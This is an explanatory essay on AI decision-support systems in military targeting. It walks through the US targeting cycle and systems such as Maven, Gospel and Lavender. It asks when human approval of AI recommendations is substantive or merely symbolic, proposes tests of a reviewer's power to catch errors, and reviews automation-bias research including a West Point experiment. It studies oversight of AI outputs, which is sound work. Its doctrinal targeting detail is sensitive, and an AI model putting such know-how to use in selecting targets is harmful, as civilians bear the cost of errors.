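# Symbolic human involvement in AI-assisted targeting

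## How targets are chosen and where AI comes in

Armed forces now use AI decision support systems (AI-DSS) to help find and rank the people and places they attack. These systems analyse data and give people information or recommendations for a decision that formally remains theirs. Militaries that use them say that a human makes the final decision. Critics reply that the human's part can become symbolic, meaning that the rules require a person's approval but the person has little or no power to change a wrong recommendation. A decision to strike is made up of smaller decisions by different people, and AI can enter at almost any stage, so the dispute is hard to follow without knowing how a military picks a target.

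### The targeting cycle

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines targeting as the process of selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each. A target can be a building, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something virtual. The targeting cycle covers all the work from finding and vetting a target to approving, striking and assessing it. Each country has its own version, and the one below follows the doctrine that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) issued for all the services. It is a better guide to the steps than to today's exact rules. Life.ru's Russian news item *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon has revised its targeting doctrine and expects to give AI a larger part in future.

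The Joint Chiefs distinguish deliberate targeting from dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting is for targets that planners know about and prepare for in advance. Dynamic targeting is for targets that turn up or become urgent during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. The category depends on timing, so a mobile missile launcher can be a deliberate target and a building can be a dynamic one.

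Deliberate targeting begins with the joint force commander, who commands the forces of all services in an operation and sets its objectives. Intelligence analysts and targeteers (staff specially trained to analyse targets) work from those objectives towards specific targets. They might start with an enemy's air defences, break them into radar sites, missile sites and airfields, and end with one runway. When they find a person, building or object worth pursuing, they put it forward as a candidate, a step called nomination. They then open an electronic folder to hold the intelligence, planning and legal information on the candidate.

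Then someone has to establish what the candidate is and what it does. Sensors pick up physical features but often can't show function, and the U.S. Air Force concedes that a plausible answer about function can take speculation and a good deal of inference. An image may show a walled compound with vehicles outside, but somebody has to infer whether the compound is a barracks or a clinic.

US intelligence agencies can vet the candidate target, which means checking that the staff have described it correctly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and intend it for targets that carry a high risk of misdescription or that may serve civilians as well as the military. They reason that vetting every target would overstretch the agencies and draw effort away from the risky cases. If an agency does express doubt about a target, its answer does not bind the commander.

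Next, a board or similar body validates the candidate by checking that it fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The candidate joins the target list only after it passes this check. Intelligence staff keep a separate no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. They have to update it continuously, because it can protect a place only if someone has entered it.

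Weapons specialists match munitions to the target, and trained and certified staff estimate the civilian harm each option would cause. The Joint Chiefs do not allow decisions to rest on the estimate alone. If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

Military lawyers advise at all levels of command and review the choice of both targets and forces. They work mainly with three rules. The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks that they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires them to do everything feasible to verify their targets and limit harm to civilians.

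The commanders of the air, land and naval forces propose validated targets for the coming period, and staff merge the proposals into one ranked list. The joint force commander then approves, changes or rejects the list, or delegates this decision. Approval at this level usually covers many targets at once, and the approver relies on a folder that other people built for information about any single target.

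Orders then go to the units, whose crews plan the mission, confirm the target's identity and location, and check that striking it still serves a purpose. If it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, the weapon's performance and any harm to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again.

Dynamic targeting compresses this work into six steps: find, fix (confirm identity and location), track, target, engage and assess. Validation, the harm estimate, the choice of weapon and the approval all happen in the "target" step. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour as in deliberate targeting but accept less detail about the target. They advise staffs to settle as much as possible beforehand. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete the sequence with a "much abbreviated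 coordination and approval process".

An example from Afghanistan in 2003 long predates today's AI tools. In the Sami Ghar mountains, analysts combined signals intercepts, reports from human sources and imagery to establish a target's pattern of behaviour. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village. Staff used imagery to assess the risk to civilians, and the crew of an AC-130 gunship identified the target, received clearance and attacked. The attack killed eight of the enemy, according to the damage assessment. The same evening, a drone spotted about 25 Taliban fighters leaving down a narrow valley, and planners used the sighting to prepare the next attacks.

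### What software does in the cycle

Decision support software is decades old. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that uses a simple formula to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, so the same input always yields the same output. The AI versions extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard to follow how they get from input to output. Nadibaidze and her co-authors use the word "support" with some reluctance because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, which is in question.

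Four systems recur in the debate.

The Maven Smart System, which the US data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, puts drone video, satellite imagery and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and lets a user assign a weapon to them. Every US regional command uses it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and US forces relied on it in the 2026 war with Iran.

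Israel's Gospel nominates buildings and other structures. The Israeli military has said that it uses the system to produce targets at a fast pace.

The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in 2024 that Lavender, another Israeli system, rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The Israeli military describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and denies that it is a list of people cleared for attack.

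Ukraine's Delta system merges drone video, satellite images and reports from troops into a shared live map of the battlefield. Software connected to it detects Russian vehicles and equipment in drone footage.

The first argument for such tools is the volume of imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, quotes an estimate by the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Object-detection models therefore scan the images first and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst then has to confirm or correct the label.

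The next step is merging the data. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Maven programme, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. The military's best argument for using such software is probably that people could have more time for judgement if it takes over the collecting.

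An analyst can check the label "tank" against the picture, but no photograph shows whether someone belongs to an armed group. A person's score is based on their resemblance to other people. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes systems that flag people because data on their daily habits correlate with data on others already under suspicion. A reviewer who wants to test the score therefore needs separate intelligence about that person.

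A system that ranks targets by priority subtly influences which ones a user looks at. Later in the targeting cycle, Maven can propose and rank aircraft or other weapons for a strike by distance, fuel and time to reach the target, and one US start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps choose the munition. Blanchard and Bruun also note proposals for mapping critical infrastructure with AI to improve estimates of civilian harm. During the strike phase, an Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a chosen target reaches a given place. After a strike, AI can help assess the damage.

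Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the newest addition. CSIS writes that in Maven they answer questions in ordinary language, analyse documents that users upload, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. Anthropic's model Claude has powered these functions, including, according to press reports, during the war with Iran. In 2026, after a contract dispute with Anthropic, President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from Claude within six months. CSIS found it unclear which other companies' models, if any, Maven would offer.

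Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Analysts ask the system for targets in an area. It merges intercepted messages, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The system offers one, with a revised harm estimate and a note that the available bomb has a larger blast radius. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk of losing the target against the added danger to civilians. People make every formal decision in this case, but they base each one on material that the software has selected and arranged.

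Such tools can reduce the number of people involved in targeting. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. With a cell that small, far fewer people can notice a mistake, unless the military assigns some of the freed staff to checking.

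In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged commanders to automate the steps of the targeting cycle where possible, but in the same appendix they warned against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise". They gave the example of a system that automatically pulls in weather data. Its user may not know the data's weaknesses, or whether a forecaster has reviewed it, and may then make a risky decision based on stale information.

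Sources disagree about how far into the targeting cycle AI reaches. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* defends Israel's practice on the ground that its forces use AI only to gather intelligence early in a target's "life cycle", before corroboration and review by legal advisers. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from reports of the same war that the systems now help identify, select and nominate targets. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because nomination also comes early in the cycle. It determines what everyone later in the process will examine, and whether their checks can undo a bad nomination depends on how people carry them out, not on where AI is used in the sequence.

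### Autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition, and that the Pentagon's definitions are based on the operator's role rather than the sophistication of the technology. An autonomous weapon does not have to contain AI, and some classifications include landmines.

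Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from AI-DSS by when they are used and how their mistakes lead to harm. Autonomous weapons operate only in the phase when forces carry out the mission, whereas an AI-DSS can be used throughout the targeting cycle. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, but the same mistake by an AI-DSS leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The safety of an AI-DSS therefore depends heavily on whether its users can challenge or disregard its output.

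A human is "in the loop" if an attack cannot proceed until a person approves it, and "on the loop" if the attack goes ahead unless a person stops it. An AI-DSS has a human in the loop by definition. The Pentagon's categories are similar. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* quotes the Pentagon's directive, which defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it.

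The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs weapons but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, not AI decision-support systems. They want the Pentagon to add rules for human oversight of these systems. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

The boundary is less firm in practice than in the definitions. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator fires at the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. Changing the mode therefore changes the system's category. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan's report for the defence publisher Janes, describes an arrangement in which the software sends a target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to confirm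 it by releasing the missile. The pilot counts as being in the loop even if they know little about how the target was selected.

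## The difference between assisting a decision and replacing it

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare a required approval, such as the pilot's release of the missile, to a gate. They count even the most routine mandatory signature as a gate, but they conclude that someone who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging any of them, is not overseeing anything.

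A required approval therefore can't show by itself whether software is assisting a decision or replacing it. Review is substantive when a person's examination can detect a wrong recommendation and stop it. If the person who approved a recommendation could have done little or nothing about an error in it, their involvement was symbolic. Writers on civilian AI make the same distinction. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in the use of language models, contrasts substantive review with "ceremonial" review, which amounts to a formal sign-off.

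A recommendation can be wrong even if the software has identified the target correctly. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a 2023 conference session at which Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross pointed out that software can detect a weapon in someone's hands without judging whether the law allows soldiers to attack that person at that moment. A reviewer therefore has to catch both mislabelled targets and correctly labelled targets that nobody should attack.

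### Reliance, delegation and carelessness

People often follow instruments without giving up their decisions, as when a navigator trusts a tested compass but still decides where to sail. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, accept that deferring to a machine can be rational, particularly when it reliably outperforms people at a task they can't verify or would need unreasonably long to check. They illustrate the limit with a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy but isn't confident. The software rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the software's data contain too few people with such incomes, but follows it anyway because it has usually been right. This reliance is unreasonable because the officer had a specific reason to distrust the software in this case.

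A user can reasonably rely on a system without seeing inside it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who can't read the animal's mind but picks up on small cues about what it is likely to do. A skilled operator knows roughly when the system is nearing its limits.

In open delegation, a commander hands a class of decisions to a machine and says so. Wood and Rebera describe a commander who can handle the present threats but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. She might let a system intercept incoming missiles by itself to save her attention for other decisions. This may be wise or reckless, but nobody claims that a person approved each interception. With symbolic involvement, the organisation still claims that a human decides. Wilson, Swana and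 colleagues coined the title of *Humanwashing* (2026) by analogy with "greenwashing". It refers to the use of phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look safer. Jovchevski and his co-authors argue that a fatal error is morally more troubling when a human in the loop deferred to the machine than when a fully autonomous system with openly delegated authority made the same error.

A reviewer who has the evidence, time and authority to check a target but doesn't bother is negligent, and their superiors can discipline or replace them. Replacing the reviewer won't help if the arrangement gives no reviewer a real chance to check. Jovchevski and his colleagues make this point about press reports that Israeli analysts spent only seconds on each target. In their view, if the analysts had no reasonable time to verify anything, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system,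 not from automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Carelessness can also become part of the arrangement over time, making the approvals symbolic, if superiors know that most reviewers approve targets without checking them and let it continue.

### Control and practical judgement

Philosophers developed similar ideas in the debate over autonomous weapons. Early proposals would keep a human in or on the loop. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes how writers came to think this was not enough, because a person may be unable to supervise a machine that works far faster and on a far larger scale than people can. They began to call for "meaningful human control", a disputed standard under which people must have enough understanding, time and authority to direct the use of force.

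Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave "meaningful human control" a philosophical foundation. They adapted an idea from the debate on free will, that people control their conduct if it responds to reasons, and set two conditions. The "tracking" condition requires the people and machine together to respond to the "human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances" (*Meaningful human control*, 2021). *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) states this as a counterfactual: a system tracks a reason only if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. If the relevant reason is that the person in the building is a fighter, the system tracks it only if the strike would not have gone ahead had the person been a civilian. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating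 the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for what it does.

These conditions apply to the people and the machine together, so an arrangement could arguably meet them even if the person who approves strikes contributes nothing. For example, a very accurate system might have a designer who understands it thoroughly and an approver who is asleep with a finger on the button. Strikes would still track the right reasons because of the machine, and responsibility would trace back to the designer. Symbolic involvement concerns only what the approver contributes.

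*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) proposes, as a minimum standard, that human judgement must be part of the explanation for why a particular target was struck. It isn't enough that the strike required a human action, because a person who only presses the button meets that condition too.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, extend meaningful human control from autonomous weapons to decision support. On their account, the human's role is to catch the machine's failures, be accountable for the outcome, and ensure that a moral agent takes the decision. They argue that giving a person the last word does not guarantee all of this, because haste, information overload and pressure from superiors can leave only a "procedural façade of control".

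Wood and Rebera say a person could contribute practical judgement, which a machine can't. This is the ability to see what matters in a situation without working it out from rules. One of their examples is the "naked soldier", an enemy fighter found bathing or enjoying the sun. A targeting system might correctly identify the fighter as a lawful target, but a human might still ask whether to shoot. Wood and Rebera argue that nobody can write this sensitivity down as rules, and that developers would probably have built it into the systems already if they could. Their argument is weaker than it looks, because modern AI learns many patterns that nobody has written down. A less ambitious reason to want a human check is that people and machines tend to make different mistakes. Amoroso and his co-authors note that researchers trying to fool image-recognition systems have produced errors that a human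 observer would easily avoid.

Some scholars doubt that "control" is the right idea. At the session Woodcock reported, Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, objected that the word turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question and treats the human as someone who judges separately from the machine. Anna Greipl makes the related point in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that people build their assumptions into these systems, which in turn shape how users see a situation, often without their noticing. Both objections are fair, and they are a reason to measure how much a reviewer can do instead of certifying that control exists.

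### Five tests of substantive review

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for replacing claims that a human is in the loop with explicit tests of the human's power to review. Five tests cover most of the requirements in the literature: independent information, time, competence, authority to refuse, and sensitivity.

The reviewer needs information about the target that doesn't depend on the recommendation. Baum and Laux suggest asking whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means. A radiologist can look at the scan that the software flagged and consider the patient's history, but a surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour only through an AI overlay has nothing to check the overlay against. Davidovic gives the example of a prosecutor who charges an innocent man. The police reported that the man owned the right type of gun and that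 someone like him was seen nearby, but left out his video alibi. The prosecutor may have been conscientious, but the outcome depended on what the police chose to include. An analyst who sees only the data the software has selected is in the same position.

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar sharply distinguishes tools that display information, which leave the user free to assess it, from tools that generate target profiles, which in her view prevent the user from understanding the context. This distinction seems too categorical, because a profile that links to the original video and intercepts may leave the reviewer better informed than many unsorted screens would. Greipl's point also implies that no reviewer is completely independent of the system. For this test, the reviewer needs at least one source that would probably look different if the recommendation were wrong.

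How much time is enough depends on the case. Klonowska observed that a user with one hour to decide will deal with a system quite differently from a user with five. Wood and Rebera add that judgement is finite and that fatigue and stress deplete it, so the two-hundredth file of a shift may get worse treatment than the tenth even if the reviewer takes as long over it. Checking also uses up the time the software was supposed to save. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, argues that when general-purpose AI takes over analytical work, an organisation can get the promised productivity only to the extent that it relaxes human oversight. Amoroso and his colleagues see the same problem in nuclear early warning. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and verifying an AI alert could take up all the time gained by receiving it sooner.

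Competence means knowing about both the targets and the software. Wood and Rebera concede that hardly anyone is expert in both, and they don't think a commander needs a developer's knowledge. But they expect the commander to have some idea of what mistakes the system might make and how serious they could be, and not to use it without that understanding.

The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse, and a formal right to do so may have little effect in practice. Jovchevski and his co-authors cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider risk-assessment software particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk. Amoroso and his colleagues describe the same incentive for military operators, who can blame the machine if they follow it but get the blame themselves if they override it and the override goes wrong.

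The sensitivity test measures whether a reviewer's answer would change if the recommendation were wrong. A reviewer passes if they are considerably more likely to reject wrong recommendations than right ones.

Review requires sensitivity, because a reviewer who would give the same answer whether the recommendation was right or wrong isn't filtering out errors. It requires authority, because a reviewer without it could notice every error and be ignored. It also requires independent information, because even a careful reviewer can't detect an error if everything they see would look the same either way. Reviewers need some time and competence too, but the minimum varies by case. An expert may see in five seconds that a "tank" is a lorry, while a novice may spend a week on a walled compound and still not know whether it is a barracks or a clinic. Beyond that minimum, more time and training help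 but don't guarantee effective review, since a well-informed expert with ample time and full authority can still approve recommendations regardless of whether they are right.

### Three reviewers

A made-up example shows why sensitivity has to be measured directly. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 right and 100 wrong. Reviewer A approves all of them. Reviewer B examines them and rejects 125, of which 80 are wrong and 45 are right. Reviewer C also rejects 125 but picks them at random.

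| Reviewer | Approval rate | Wrong recommendations stopped (of 100) | Right recommendations rejected (of 900) | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| B | 87.5% | 80 | 45 | 2.3% |
| C | 87.5% | about 13 | about 112 | 10% |

B approves 875 recommendations, and 20 of them (2.3 percent) are wrong. C also approves 875 but chooses blindly, so the approved group contains the same proportion of errors as the original list. About 87 of the 875 are wrong, or 10 percent, which is no better than A's proportion. C prevents some wrongful strikes, but only by reducing the total number of strikes.

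B and C have the same approval rate, so an approval rate can't show whether review is substantive. If a military announces that its officers turn down one recommendation in eight, they could be working like B or like C. Real reviewers don't reject recommendations at random, but some might reject files with blurry pictures, or reject a few each day to look diligent. If those habits had nothing to do with whether the target was right, the effect would be much the same as rejecting at random.

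B differs from C in the gap between the rejection rates for wrong and right recommendations. B rejects 80 percent of the wrong recommendations and 5 percent of the right ones. C rejects 12.5 percent of each, and A rejects none. To calculate the gap, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong, either by investigating later or by planting known errors in the list.

### Hard cases

Suppose the system makes one wrong recommendation in 1,000 and the reviewer agrees with it almost every time. The approval rate will look like Reviewer A's, but the review is substantive if the reviewer would have stopped an error. Baum and Laux make a similar point about a supervisor who watches attentively and never steps in. The supervisor changes no outcome, but others can still learn something from the silence, because the supervisor would have objected to a bad output.

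Substantive review of such a system may not be worth having, though. A reviewer with B's rates would have an 80 percent chance of catching the single error but would also reject about 50 good recommendations. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), sets a stricter standard and counts oversight as meaningful only if it improves the system's decisions. Whether this reviewer meets that standard depends on how much worse it is to attack a family than to let a fighter go. Many people would accept losing the 50 targets, but a force under fire might not.

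Another reviewer can veto targets but never add any. A veto is enough for substantive review as defined here, because it can stop a wrong recommendation, which is all that someone wrongly flagged by the software needs from the reviewer. But the reviewer has no influence over what the software leaves out. Every target on the list might be lawful while a more important one, or one with fewer civilians nearby, never appears. By Davidovic's standard, the reviewer's judgement helps to explain why some buildings were spared, but not why the list contained these buildings rather than others. The software may therefore still have replaced people in setting priorities, even though the review of each target is substantive.

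The third case is a commander who sets the rules, such as how high a person's score must be before the system nominates them, but never sees an individual target. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) treats control of weapons as spread across a hierarchy and a chain of decisions, and on that view such a commander may have a good deal of control. Baum and Laux call the role anticipatory. The person limits in advance which decisions the system can produce, and revises the limits after seeing how it behaves, but can't correct a particular decision. The commander is therefore substantively involved in setting the rules, provided that reports of errors reach them and would lead them to change the threshold, but they don't review any single strike. If the military says that a human approved each attack, someone else must have done so for the claim to be true.

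### The critics' argument

Critics of AI-assisted targeting seldom set out their case step by step, but most versions come down to five claims:

1. A decision to kill requires human judgement.
2. In practice, the system's output settles who or what is attacked.
3. The reviewer cannot check the output, or does not.
4. The reviewer's approval is therefore not an act of judgement.
5. This changes who is killed.

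In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Villar objects that this red line suggests a human's authorisation is the main safeguard, when in her view some systems reduce that authorisation to a "nominal input".

The demand for human judgement has both a legal and a moral basis. The laws of war require people to assess each attack, and *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision, even if experts agree that the machine got it right. The best reply is that people may judge badly. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so ignore AI advice when it would help most. He thinks they should commit in advance to following it, as Odysseus had himself tied to the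 mast.

Davidovic explains why an AI system's output might settle a targeting decision. The data on potential targets largely explain why one target is struck and not another, so whoever or whatever selects the data has made most of the decision. But long before AI, commanders relied on target folders that other people had put together, and selecting the evidence doesn't settle the decision if people later in the process reject bad nominations. Her argument is about agents built on large language models, which can choose what data to collect and when to consult a human. She says it is unclear how far militaries have got in using them for this work, and she accepts that human control can reduce the risks of simpler object-recognition systems.

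Whether reviewers check the output probably varies between units and tasks. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, said at the 2023 session that people can catch errors when software detects objects in satellite images, but that there is much less of a human buffer when it selects actions. People also sometimes reject a machine's correct output, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) studies this alongside automation bias at the US Military Academy and among the general public.

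If reviewers do not check a system's recommendations, their approval does not seem to be judgement. A defender could answer, drawing on Wood and Rebera, that deciding to rely on a system one knows well is itself a judgement. Jovchevski and his co-authors have a good response, which is that a system's track record is a reason to trust the system, but the reviewer must justify killing a particular person. The system's general reliability is not enough to do that, especially when there was evidence against the recommendation.

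The claim that all this changes who is killed doesn't follow from the other four. It requires comparing the targets chosen with the software to those people would have chosen without it, and analysts who are tired and have little information make mistakes too. If the software is more accurate than they are, fewer civilians might die even if human approval were entirely symbolic. Someone who objects on grounds of dignity would still think this wrong, but someone concerned with the number of wrongful deaths would have to compare how many occur with and without the software.

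## Whether people defer to a machine's recommendation

The critics' claim that reviewers do not check a system's output is partly about psychology, and researchers had tested it on pilots and doctors long before any military had AI to nominate targets. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 experiment in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist directed them to shut down the wrong engine. Three-quarters of them did so, even though the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. Only a quarter of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

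### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists call the pilots' mistake an error of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, a pilot using autopilot may let the aircraft drift off altitude because no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter shows the drift. In targeting, a reviewer who approves a strike on a lorry that the software has labelled a tank makes an error of commission. A reviewer who overlooks a playground in the image because the software raised no warning about civilians makes an error of omission. Errors of omission are probably harder to catch, since there is no recommendation to question.

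Jovchevski and his co-authors count either error as automation bias only if someone with the right training could realistically have found and recognised evidence that the machine was wrong.

One of the two main explanations for the bias is that checking takes effort, so people accept the machine's answer instead of looking for information themselves. In a study of electronic prescribing, 120 final-year medical students worked through simulated cases. In the simpler cases, wrong advice from the software raised errors of commission by about 66 percent compared with having no software, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

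The other explanation is overtrust, where people look at the evidence but believe the machine anyway. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 cases they dropped their own assessment for the AI's. An expert who is unsure may reasonably defer, but here deferring improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. Saving effort can't explain those 38 errors, because the experts had already made their own estimates.

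Jovchevski and his colleagues call it "weak" automation bias when people fail to check a machine's recommendation, and "strong" automation bias when they defer to it despite contrary evidence. Giving a reviewer better evidence might help with the weak form but would do less for the strong one. Warnings can also backfire. In one experiment, participants trusted an automated aid more after hearing why it might err, even though the researchers had told them that they made half as many mistakes as the aid.

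People are more prone to automation bias when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis, so a ranked list of aircraft for a strike is probably riskier than a yellow box around a vehicle. Experience does not reliably protect against the bias. Wrong AI suggestions made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms, and in one study, experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

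High reliability can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A likely reason is that checking rarely finds an error when the machine is nearly always right, so people stop doing it. A good record can also mislead operators when conditions change. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that systems built on fixed rules often perform poorly in new situations. An operator who learned to trust a system in exercises may therefore trust it too much in the opening days of an unfamiliar war, when it is probably least reliable.

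More accurate software can still be the better choice for a military, even if it makes reviewers less alert. Suppose one system makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and its alert reviewers catch 80 of them. Another makes 10 errors in 1,000, and its complacent reviewers catch two. Fewer errors get through with the second system, eight compared with 20. But its reviewers contribute very little, and a military that cites them as a safeguard is exaggerating what they do.

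Algorithm aversion can be just as harmful as automation bias. People often override a machine after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms them overall. In targeting, a reviewer might dismiss a correct warning that a building is a school, which could cause the deaths that human review is supposed to prevent. The same staff could show both tendencies, accepting the software's labels for vehicles too readily while ignoring its estimates of civilian harm.

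### The West Point experiment

Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin ran the experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* to see whether future officers are especially prone to either tendency. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

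Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They judged it by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

Participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in training. They randomized whether the advice was correct.

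The researchers measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those rounds participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Their main results use two different denominators.

| Result | Cadets | Public | Share of which rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
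| Switched to follow wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice only |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |

The 3.9 percent figure understates how readily the cadets followed wrong advice, because it is a share of all 516 rounds and the AI was right in about half of them. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles the rate for both groups. The adjusted estimates, 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, also account for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. Even these may understate the tendency, because some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI and had no answer to switch. On either measure, though, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public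 did.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative. The researchers conclude that both groups rejected correct advice at about the same rate, and that people were far more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. They say they analysed only cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals don't fit that description. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The paper's total is 516, so it must include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI.

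A cadet who had the right answer, heard the AI confirm it and kept it therefore seems to count as averse to algorithms. Such cases could account for most of the 229. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. If they did as well in the easier timed rounds, they already agreed with about 200 of the roughly 258 correct recommendations, which would leave about 30 real refusals among the 229. The true number depends on how often their first answers were right, but the 44 percent is not evidence that cadets turned down good advice nearly half the time or that the two groups were equally averse.

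The researchers suggest that military training and education about AI protected the cadets from wrong advice, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets scored higher on background in AI, but in the adjusted analysis this background did not predict who followed wrong advice. Other traits of the people who apply to West Point or are admitted there might explain the difference.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 percent of the time) as when it was described as still in training (4.6 percent). The two advisers were wrong equally often, so the cadets were responding to a claim about the adviser and not to its mistakes. The researchers treat the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in ordinary life, where testing is usually some evidence of quality. A commander who hears that a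 targeting system has passed its tests is in much the same position as the cadets, responding to a claim about the system.

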